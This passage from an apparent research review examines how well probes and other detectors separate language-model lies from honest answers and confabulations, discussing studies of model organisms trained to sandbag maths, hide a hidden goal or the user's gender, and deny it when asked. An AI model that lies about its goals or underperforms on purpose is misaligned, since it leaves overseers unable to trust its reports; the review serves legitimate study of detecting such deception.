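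The probes were more accurate overall. On GPT-J, they were right on 88.6% of the science questions, compared with 84.1% for the outputs, and on 71.0% of the CREAK claims, compared with 50.4%. But confident contradictions between probe and output were common only in CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. On the other two sets, most disagreements arose because the output or the probe was unsure.

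Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. The probes had also been trained on labelled examples, while the models had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kinds of question, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three sets. A probe can therefore give a better answer than the model even when the model is not being deceptive.

The low number of "deception" cases is weak evidence about current models, which can follow an instruction to lie far better than GPT-J could. The objection still applies to them. If a probe gives "3 July" a low probability and the model states it anyway, the model may be lying, or the probe may be more accurate than the model's output.

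### Which answers the lies were compared with

Suppose a probe separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.95. That doesn't show whether it can separate lies from confabulations, which it must do to help with the disputed birthday. The probe could have reached 0.95 by detecting either that the model represents its statement as false or that nothing in the model supports the statement. In the first case, a confabulation should score about as low as an honest answer. In the second, it could score as high as a lie.

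Most studies can't settle this because they remove confabulations before the test begins. Cooney and colleagues keep only trivia questions that the model answers correctly when nothing encourages it to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues ask each question five times and drop it if the model disagrees with the accepted answer. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues keep a question only if the model gives the same answer all ten times it is asked. These precautions are sensible, since a model can't knowingly misstate something it doesn't know, but they leave only lies and true answers, with no confabulations to compare them with.

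Two studies do include the second comparison. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, measures how complex a model's activations are while it reads and answers a prompt. The activations of all the tokens form a table, which a standard calculation breaks down into patterns of decreasing size σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The score, called residual rank, is the share that the eight largest patterns leave out:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

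Nyoma expected a model that contradicts what it knows to have more complex activations than one that is simply wrong. On Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), average complexity was 0.117 for honest answers, 0.198 for hallucinations and 0.300 for lies told in a role-play. The scores for lies and hallucinations did not overlap, so the AUROC was 1.0. Qwen2.5-7B showed a smaller difference in the same direction (0.227 for hallucinations and 0.279 for lies). On the smallest Qwen model, hallucinations also scored above honest answers, so the measure partly tracked uncertainty.

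This is the comparison needed for the disputed birthday, but the prompts may explain much of the result. All the role-play lies used the same template. Residual rank also depends on length, and a text of eight tokens or fewer always scores 0 because its table has at most eight patterns. Nyoma tested the effect of length by padding the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" until they were as long as the lying ones. The lies still scored higher for all 20 facts. But repeating one word adds length without much variety, so it is a weak substitute for a role-play instruction.

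Nyoma also trained a "naive liar", a version of GPT-2 taught only wrong answers, and compared it with a version that answered truthfully unless the prompt contained a trigger word. The naive liar scored 0.077, while the triggered lies scored 0.165. This is a clever control for wrongness, but the trigger appeared only in the prompts for the triggered lies and may itself have raised their score. GPT-2 may also have learned some of the facts during pretraining, in which case some of the naive liar's answers contradicted what it had learned.

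*Can LLMs Lie?* makes the other comparison by plotting activations from Llama 3.1 8B for truths, hallucinations (wrong answers to honest prompts) and lies (wrong answers to prompts that ask for them). The three groups separate, more clearly in deeper layers, and the hallucinations are generally closer to the truths than the lies are. One would expect this if the model represented only the lies as false.

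Here too, only the lies followed an instruction to lie. Chat models process a few formatting tokens just before a reply. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers disrupted lying by stopping information from words such as "lie" from reaching those tokens around layers 11 and 12. The plot may therefore reflect the instruction as much as the falsehood. The paper gives no score for separating lies from hallucinations, and the answers it counts as hallucinations may include slips on questions the model could answer.

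*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two equally hostile versions of Mistral 7B, one deceptive and the other apparently acting out of conviction. A probe on the middle layers flagged the deceptive version 96% of the time, the version with apparent conviction 21%, and the honest base model 33%.

A probe meant to separate knowing falsehoods from sincere ones should miss the believer, even though that is a failure when the goal is to catch dangerous models. However, a false alarm rate of a third is far too high for judging single statements. The believer is also only a rough stand-in for a confabulator, since it has a settled view and a model that invents a birthday has none.

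### The instruction to deceive

Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a truth probe scoring below 0.5 on a deceptive model may have learned something other than truth. The low score alone is not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The model replies with a letter whose meaning changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading the letter.

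If the probe trains only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same. Nothing in the training data shows which of the two the probe has learned. With a rival they are always opposites, so a probe that has learned the required answer gets the truth exactly backwards:

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the required answer = 1

One version of Gemma 2 9B learned through rewards to deceive every rival. Across three training runs, the probe trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations, so the model still encoded the true bit.

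The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including lies labeled with the true bit. Someone investigating a model that nobody has caught lying would not have such examples. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe could still recover the bit, but only from deeper layers, and none of the models in that version deceived rivals reliably.

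Checking a probe on more honest answers would not reveal the problem. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a newly trained probe and a probe carried over from a reference wording both classified every ally conversation correctly. On rival conversations, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

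Instruction probes have a related weakness. Their training label records whether the prompt asked for deception, which isn't always what the model did. If each instruction appears equally often, the label matches the model's behaviour at this rate:

agreement = ½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

Here *d*ₕ is the share of answers that are lies when the model is told to be honest, and *d*ₗ is the share when it is told to deceive. If a model never lies when told to be honest and lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is 0.8, so a fifth of the labels are wrong.

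Jayabahu tested whether instruction probes could tell lies from true answers when every prompt asked for deception. Only two of the five test sets contained enough of both, and the AUROCs on those sets were 0.607 and 0.080. Jayabahu also inserted replies that stated no value for the bit, and so could not be lies, and the probes still separated the two instructions.

The evidence comes from one artificial game with single-letter answers, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that it explains failures elsewhere. But the evidence does show that a high-scoring instruction probe may not be detecting lies.

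### Role-play and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes follow the facts or the character a model is playing. They had three models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They checked the 8,916 answers by hand.

With the original prompts, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the role. In a fairer test, the researchers put both true and false answers after the role-play prompt, replacing the character's answer with the true one where needed.

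They also tested whether probes had learned to detect obedience. For example, the instruction might be to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers might be "(13)", which is true but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is false but correctly formatted. On such pairs, a probe should score 1 if it reads truth and 0 if it reads obedience.

| Probe, on Llama 3.3 70B | Original prompts | Same role for both answers | Truth against obedience |
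|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instruction (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New statement probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The follow-up probe did worst when both answers had the same role. Its score of 0.328 means it usually rated the true answer as more like a lie than the false one. This makes some sense if the probe tracks whether a statement matches the character's beliefs, since a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is being insincere.

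Whether this counts as missing a lie depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues include any statement that contradicts what the model says when acting as an ordinary assistant, while Ren and colleagues exclude obvious role-play. On either definition, a tester should not rely on the follow-up probe when a model has been given a role, because the probe may flag the true statements.

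Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe with added cases in which the prompt tells the model always to answer incorrectly. In these cases, the false answer both follows the instruction and is more probable, so the probe can separate the groups only by truth. Jayabahu's mixed training likewise includes cases where the rival explanations predict different labels.

The new probe scored at least 0.90 on all three models in both role-play tests. It may still have learned a shortcut that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but some other factor made it score only 0.171 when both answers had the same role.

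A probe that reads truth in this way would suit the disputed birthday, since a knowing misstatement is one that the model represents as false. But von Klinski and colleagues tested it only on facts that the models knew, so we can't tell from their results whether an invented date would score like a truth, a falsehood or something in between.

### Lies from prompts and lies from training

A tester needs a threshold to judge a single statement, and a small mistake in setting it can change the result greatly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their instruction probe caught 96% of the lies in a role-playing test with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code.

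The method was supposed to average the token scores within each reply and set the threshold so that 1% of the replies exceeded it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and took the top 1% of those. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The AUROCs, which Jayabahu gives as 0.96 to 0.999, don't depend on a threshold, so the error doesn't affect them.

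Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

Two of the detectors were the instruction probe and the follow-up probe. The third, from Pacchiardi and colleagues, needed no activations. It asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and looked for a telltale pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The fourth was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript, including any written reasoning, and judged whether the model had lied.

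All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). This is encouraging because more capable models might have been better at hiding their lies. But these models lied because a prompt told them to, and a model that lies because of its training has no such prompt for a detector to pick up.

To test lies of that sort, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They used seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, deliberately failing maths questions in English and secretly assuming that the user is a woman. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make minor edits, and trained the model on the edited replies without the prompt.

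The trained models mentioned the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. One was asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. It reasoned that the user was female and wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it noted in its reasoning that it knew the answer, then replied that it had no information about it.

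The researchers compared such denials with honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians for the detectors that don't read the transcript.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
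|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still usually scored lies higher than honest answers. Its accuracy was close to guessing because the threshold no longer fitted. For example, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of honest answers but only 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A tester with labelled examples from the same model could choose a better threshold, but investigators lack those labels in a real case.

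Training caused only part of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the instruction probe and the unrelated questions already scored at or near chance (0.50 and 0.51). Both methods failed on this type of lie whether prompting or training produced it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its lower score on the trained models seems to come from the training.

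The judge that read the transcripts kept an accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had included only lies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which helped any judge that could read that reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, the judge scored only 0.53.

### Whether the trained liars were lying

A low score on a trained model can mean the detector missed a lie. It can also mean the model wasn't lying, because it had come to believe the falsehood or learned it as a reflex.

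Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms from earlier studies and found that the developers of three had checked only behaviour. The developers of one, whose models did badly on tests unless given a password, wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (failing on purpose). In another family, the model gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data. This is better evidence, but the model might have learned to produce suitable hints without representing the word as a secret.

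The best evidence came from models trained to hide the user's gender, because the assumed gender also affected their answers to questions that didn't ask about it. But when Cooney and colleagues tried new questions, an earlier model meant to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. Their own models, based on two versions of Qwen, made the intended assumption in 60% and 78% of cases. For 94% of new maths questions, the models trained to fail at maths reasoned about failing.

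Asking the models directly would not have shown what they believed. Many earlier model organisms are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which makes false confessions even without special training. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective, and it falsely admitted to hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. A confession from a trained version of Llama is therefore weak evidence that it believes what it confesses.

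These doubts affect good results as well as bad ones. If a model has only learned a reflex, a probe that does well on it has detected something other than lying, and a probe that does badly may be correct in not flagging the model's statements as lies.

### The circularity of verifying beliefs

Researchers must show that a model believes the opposite of what it says before they can label its denial a lie. As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, this is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has already detected.

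Field studies of CBCA had a similar problem when the experts who assessed a child's statement also decided whether the abuse had happened. One remedy is to establish the truth by a method other than the one being tested. Cooney and colleagues did this by verifying the models' beliefs in their written reasoning, then testing most of the detectors without that reasoning. The models had also been trained on examples of reasoning, so their reasoning might have been a habit too, which is why the tests on new questions matter.

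This remedy only partly works. A belief that appears clearly in a model's reasoning may also be easier to find in its activations. If so, the already low scores for trained lies could overstate how well probes would work on a model whose belief doesn't appear in its reasoning.

Researchers can also check a model's beliefs through its behaviour in other contexts, as long as the check doesn't change them. Cooney and colleagues suggest that starting a model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change its belief, but supplying part of the answer might. Evidence from training can help too. A model has almost certainly learned widely known facts, so a lie about the capital of France is easier to verify than a lie about a hidden goal.

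How much the circularity matters depends on what a detector is for. A detector used as one of several tools in an audit can be useful even if it detects something that only tends to accompany lying. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors may be good enough for this. But they think detectors are far from being able to show, for example, with 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

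Hollinsworth and colleagues later did better on seven of the same trained models. They used larger probes that read several layers and many tokens, and trained them on about 153,000 transcripts in which the lies contradicted something in the conversation or a well-known fact. One of these probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC above 0.90 on four of the models. On the two models that hid the user's gender, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.83.

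Across these models and one that the team trained, the median was 0.91. A much simpler method did just as well: asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies. None of these tests included confabulations.

The probe scored only 0.63 on the model trained to fail at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it, and they support this with a second method that also reads activations. When they added an example of the bad maths to the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. But the model's denial then contradicted text in the conversation, which is the kind of lie the probe had learned to detect.

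Cooney and colleagues had found that models with this training reasoned about failing on purpose on nearly every new maths question. Both findings could be right, since a model might represent the goal while doing maths but not while answering questions about itself. The low score doesn't show whether that happened or whether the probe missed a lie.

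## Lies and honest denials in the same words

A probe that has only learned how lies are worded can't distinguish lies from honest answers when both use the same words. Suppose a model replies "I do not know the answer" to two questions, but other conversations have shown that it knows the answer to only one of them. Its reply to that question is a lie, and its other reply is honest.

### Liars' Bench

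Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks collected such replies in Liars' Bench (2025), which has seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. As in MASK, a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

| Dataset | What the model lies about |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A fact, because the prompt encourages lying |
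| Convincing game | Itself, for example by claiming to be human |
| Insider trading | Its own conduct in an insider-trading scenario |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a context that suggests someone could use it to do harm |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to such a question |
| Gender secret (fine-tuned models) | Whether it knows the user's gender |
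| Soft trigger (fine-tuned models) | Yes-or-no questions, when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase |

Lies and honest denials are worded identically in the knowledge report, where the model sees a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject and has to say only whether it knows the answer. Llama 3.3 70B lied in 139 of its 2,139 replies. The lies included 125 denials of knowledge, and another 135 denials were honest.

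These labels depend on an answer key that may be unreliable. For *Did You Lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving had a model check the question set behind both harm-pressure datasets. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong answer in the key, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. Spot checks by hand suggested a similar error rate. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer will seem not to know it, and the benchmark may count its denial as honest. Even a perfect detector would score badly if enough denials were mislabeled this way.

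### Lie types and layer depth

Probes trained on other kinds of lie often do worse than guessing on the knowledge report. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several probes on Mistral Small 3.1, using activations from one fifth and two thirds of the way through the network. They trained most of the probes partly on a separate collection of lies. For comparison, they trained a probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives AUROCs for a standard linear probe and for this comparison probe.

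| Dataset | Linear probe, one fifth | Linear probe, two thirds | Trained on the same dataset, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Deeper layers improved results on the convincing game and the gender secret but worsened them on the harm-pressure choice. No type of training lie worked best in every case. Training on omissions gave the best results on the knowledge report at both depths, while training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best option.

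Moustafa and colleagues conclude from the very low scores that the model represents a false denial of knowledge in the opposite way to a fabrication. But wording could also produce such scores, and a calculation in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) helps to show this. A detector that ignores the activations and flags every denial of knowledge would catch 125 of Llama's 139 lies (90%) and correctly pass 1,865 of its 2,000 honest answers (93%). Because its output is only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of these two rates, 0.916.

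A probe that gave every denial a low score would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.916 = 0.084. Wording alone can therefore produce a very high or very low AUROC on Llama's replies. Wording may explain less of the result on Mistral, because 1,020 of its honest replies were also denials.

One of Al Zami and colleagues' own detectors had this problem. They built it from role-play in which characters either hide what they know or are open about it. Its balanced accuracy on the knowledge report was 0.91, but it had learned to detect denials. It flagged 95% of the honest denials, 88% of the lies, and none of the honest replies in which the model said it knew the answer.

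### A direction for knowing the answer

Al Zami and colleagues then tried a method that doesn't use any lies written by the model. If the only relevant difference between a false denial and an honest one is whether the model knows the answer, a direction that tracks knowledge should separate them. They built one in four steps:

1. Claude Opus wrote 60 general-knowledge questions that a model of Llama's size can answer, and 60 that nobody can answer, about unrecorded details of real places.
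2. The researchers put each question into the format of the knowledge report, which asks the model to say only whether it knows the answer.
3. They scripted the model's reply. After every question it was "I do not know the answer." in one version and "I don't know the answer to the question." in another.
4. They recorded the activations *h* at the model's middle layer and averaged them over the reply. This gave 240 sets of activations, half of them for answerable questions.

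The knowledge direction is a difference of means, scaled to length 1:

*v* ∝ mean(*h* after answerable questions) − mean(*h* after unanswerable questions)

Both kinds of question had the same two replies, so the text of the replies can't explain the difference. The scripted denial is false after an answerable question, so a high score should indicate a lie.

They tested the direction on replies that Llama wrote itself. In 78 lies and 112 honest denials, the whole reply was "I do not know the answer." The direction separated these lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793.

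To find out how much of this could be luck, the researchers scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions. The middle 95% of the AUROCs went up to 0.733, which is high for random directions. However, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and if those questions differ in subject or difficulty, many directions will probably separate the lies from the denials to some extent.

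| Model | Lies and honest denials | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 and 112 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 and 729 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 and 128 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 and 85 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat the random directions on Llama and Mistral, but only narrowly on Qwen, where the 95% interval for its AUROC was 0.545 to 0.655. It failed on Gemma, although 34 lies are too few for a firm conclusion. Gemma's replies also shared only their opening sentence.

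The direction beat the random ones at all 16 layers tested on Mistral and at 15 of 16 on Llama, so the results for these models don't depend on a lucky choice of layer. The exception was Llama's layer 20, where the direction's AUROC was 0.531. Liars' Bench takes its probe readings from Llama at that layer.

### What the direction may have picked up

The scripted replies were identical, but a text classifier could distinguish the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction might have captured the type of question instead of the model's knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues repeated the procedure with new questions in matched pairs, which the classifier could still distinguish 86% of the time. The new direction was almost the same as the old one and had an AUROC of 0.796 on Llama's identical replies.

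They also built 1,000 directions from balanced splits of the original questions, and none matched the knowledge direction on the identical replies. These checks make it less likely that a peculiarity of the first 120 questions explains the result. A difference between the benchmark's own questions could still explain it, because the lies and honest denials in the test answered different questions.

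The researchers also removed the part of the direction that responded to the words of a denial. Its AUROC on the full knowledge report then fell from 0.865 to 0.349, but on the identical replies it barely changed, from 0.793 to 0.792. Only the tests with controlled wording therefore support the claim that the direction tracks knowledge.

The unanswerable questions are an imperfect stand-in for ignorance. Nobody can know an unrecorded detail of a building, whereas the benchmark's honest denials concern questions that have answers the model doesn't know. The scripted denial was also false after every answerable question and true after every unanswerable one, so the direction might track whether the reply is false as well as whether the model knows the answer.

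Scripting the reply "I know the answer." after the same 120 questions would help show whether the direction tracks knowledge or falsehood. The reply is true for the answerable questions, so they should still score higher than the others if the direction tracks knowledge, but lower if it tracks falsehood.

A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did about as well as the knowledge direction on Llama's identical replies (0.779), although its training had nothing to do with whether the model knew the answers. On Mistral, the probe did worse than the knowledge direction (0.766 against 0.840).

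The researchers got mixed results when they built the direction inside models fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, where the lies and the honest answers are again both denials. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.861, just above the limit of 0.824 for random directions. When the original Llama, which had never learned the secret, processed the same transcripts, the AUROC was only 0.629. This suggests that the text alone didn't reveal the lies. On Mistral, the direction failed in the fine-tuned model, with an AUROC of 0.440.

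In a small experiment, the researchers subtracted the knowledge direction from Llama's activations while it answered questions from the knowledge report without any pressure to lie. Denials rose from 5% to 70% of replies, while random directions of the same size raised them by at most 10 percentage points. The model still gave the answers it had denied knowing when asked for them in a separate check, so the direction seems to affect what the model reports about its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Adding the direction had no usable effect, and the researchers call these results only suggestive.

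Even if the direction tracks knowledge, it is too weak for judging single replies. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, it detected an average of 21% of the lies across Llama's five datasets.

### The same denial from two models

A stricter test would keep the question and the reply the same and change only what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to this with two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so its denials are lies and the other model's are honest. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. One of their larger probes separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

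This result is much stronger than the one for "I do not know the answer", but here the lies and the honest denials came from differently trained networks. A general difference between the two networks' activations might have contributed to the score, though this is less likely because the researchers trained the probe on other conversations rather than to tell these two networks apart.

Another test avoided the problem by using a single trained model. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so when asked. With users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. The probe recognised the false denials to enterprise customers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997), and it flagged only 2% of the honest denials to free users.

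Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not "believe" it has the goal while it talks to a free user, even though its weights are the same. If so, evidence that a model holds a belief in one conversation doesn't establish that it holds that belief in another.

Cooney and colleagues note that Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, while they require the model to know that it is lying at the time. This difference also matters for the knowledge report. A model might recall an answer when asked for it but fail to recognise that it knows the answer when asked only whether it does, in which case its denial would be false but sincere.

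### Recognising a name

Research on how models recognise names gives some reason to think that a signal of knowledge exists. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The features that distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name were in the middle layers.

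Changing these features affected whether the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost every question about unknown names and even claimed ignorance about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

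The Wilson Brown result suggests that confabulation can happen when a model treats a name as familiar but lacks the fact it needs, and so answers when it should decline. A tester who took the familiarity signal as proof of knowledge would mistake this confabulation for a lie.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned information, not whether the result is true. Some false answers come from associations the model has learned with the subject of the question. For example, a model might name the wrong university for a physicist because the two names often appear together. The activations for such answers overlap with those for correct facts, and existing detectors struggle to separate them. False answers without such an association are easier to detect.

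### From false denials to false claims

A false denial of knowledge is an unusually simple lie, because showing that the model knows the answer is enough to show that the denial is false. Showing that a model knows Adam Kalai's birthday isn't enough to show that its statement "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" is false, because the model could use its knowledge to give the right date or to avoid it. A knowledge direction should therefore give similar scores to a true answer and a lie about the same fact.

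Al Zami and colleagues' results don't fit this prediction. They tested the direction on answers that Cooney and colleagues had collected from models that knew the relevant facts. If the direction tracked only knowledge, its AUROC for separating lies from honest answers should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.899 on Llama and 0.236 on Gemma. The direction evidently also responds to something else, and in opposite ways in the two models.

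Smith and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a falsehood detector to find errors the model isn't aware of. Testing this claim requires examples of both knowing misstatements and confabulations.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared honest and deceptive answers to the same factual questions, but their test included no confabulations. They took multiple-choice questions on which a model had a stable belief and added a hint that pointed to a different answer. They repeated each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive answer. Their best probes separated these answers almost perfectly in all but the smaller models.

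### A matched experiment

The missing comparison needs two copies of one model that give the same false answer to the same question, where only one copy knows the truth. Researchers could create this difference through training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) taught a model some facts from a synthetic dataset and withheld others, so the researchers knew which facts it had seen. The same method could work with invented people and random birth months:

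1. Teach one copy of the model the birth months of half the people, and the other copy those of the other half. Each question is then answerable for exactly one copy.
2. Ask each copy every question in ten neutral wordings. Keep a question only if one copy reliably gives the right month and the other doesn't.
3. Ask both copies again, once neutrally and once with a reason to give a false answer. For example, the user might get a discount if the person was born in July.
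4. Compare the activations when both copies give the same wrong month in the same words.

Only the copy that learned the month can knowingly misstate it. The other copy has to invent an answer, and the discount may influence which month it picks, so ordinary confabulations require the neutral prompt. Swapping the two halves rules out the questions and any general difference between the copies as explanations for the result. The table shows what different detectors should do.

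| What the detector tracks | Lie, discount | Invention, discount | Invention, neutral | True answer, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of a belief | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The reason to lie in the prompt | High | High | Low | Low |
| Knowledge of the answer | High | Low | Low | High |
| Lack of support for the answer | High | High | High | Low |

All four detectors would give the lies a high score. In a test that compared lies only with true answers from neutral prompts, the three that don't track knowledge could look equally good. Their scores on the inventions would distinguish them.

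Researchers could also test whether lies depend on parts of the network that confabulations don't need. *Can LLMs Lie?* reports that switching off 12 of the 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in Llama 3.1 8B reduced lying to the rate at which the model gave wrong answers when it wasn't told to lie. But the model seldom got the test questions wrong, so the result provides little evidence about confabulation. In the matched experiment, switching off such heads should make the lying copy give the right month, while the other copy should still guess.

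Facts learned in a short period of extra training might be stored differently from those a model has met thousands of times, so the results might not apply to familiar facts such as the capital of France. Training on new facts can also make models hallucinate more, the effect that the synthetic-fact study was designed to investigate. The researchers would also need enough neutral answers to estimate how often the copy that has learned a month gets it wrong by mistake.

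No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest may be *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which examined a model's false claims as reinforcement learning made it more persuasive. The researchers asked saved versions of the model whether its fabricated claims were true. Because the model recognised some as false and accepted others, the researchers concluded that the fabrications came from both deception and hallucination. Later versions were worse at recognising the same fabrications, and the model made more mistakes when it answered in its persuasive role than when asked directly.

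This is useful evidence that one kind of training can produce both failures. But the recognised claims and the accepted ones had different content, and some may have been less plausible than others. The model also judged the claims after making them, so its verdicts are weak evidence of what it represented at the time.

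## Working through a disputed case by rival explanations

The matched experiment needs two copies of a model and control over what each has learned. Someone trying to explain a single false statement by a model already in use usually has only the conversation, and perhaps a chance to ask more questions. A psychologist assessing one child's testimony is in a similar position. Statement Validity Assessment (SVA), the full forensic procedure that includes CBCA, was designed for such cases. Much of its reasoning doesn't depend on how the speaker's memory works, so it should transfer to language models more easily than the content criteria do.

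### Listing the explanations first

Köhnken, Manzanero and Scott (2015), in *Statement validity assessment*, describe SVA as a way to propose explanations of where a statement came from and then try to falsify them. The expert reads the case file, lists every plausible source of the statement, and only then chooses methods. Köhnken and colleagues complain that experts often treat SVA as a lie detector and just count CBCA criteria.

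The list matters because nobody tests an explanation that isn't on it. An early list by Raskin and Esplin included the possibilities that a child had named the wrong offender, given in to pressure from an adult, or lied to help someone. Critics pointed out that it left out honest error. Köhnken and colleagues add several kinds of error and match each explanation to a method. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent for a language model.

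| Explanation | How experts examine a witness | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The witness can't give a reliable account | Tests of development and mental abilities | Check whether the model ever gets such questions right |
| Honest slip | Research on errors under similar conditions, since no test can settle the single case | Count errors across rewordings |
| False memory | How the statement first arose and how it changed | Trace the claim through the conversation, documents and saved notes |
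| Lie | Consistency between statements, CBCA, the witness's abilities and knowledge | Remove the incentive and ask again |

CBCA appears only in the last row. According to Köhnken and colleagues, Volbert and Steller concluded in a 2014 review that accounts produced by suggestion don't differ from true ones the way lies do. An expert who suspects suggestion therefore has to reconstruct when the witness first told the story, to whom, in answer to what question, and how the story changed afterwards.

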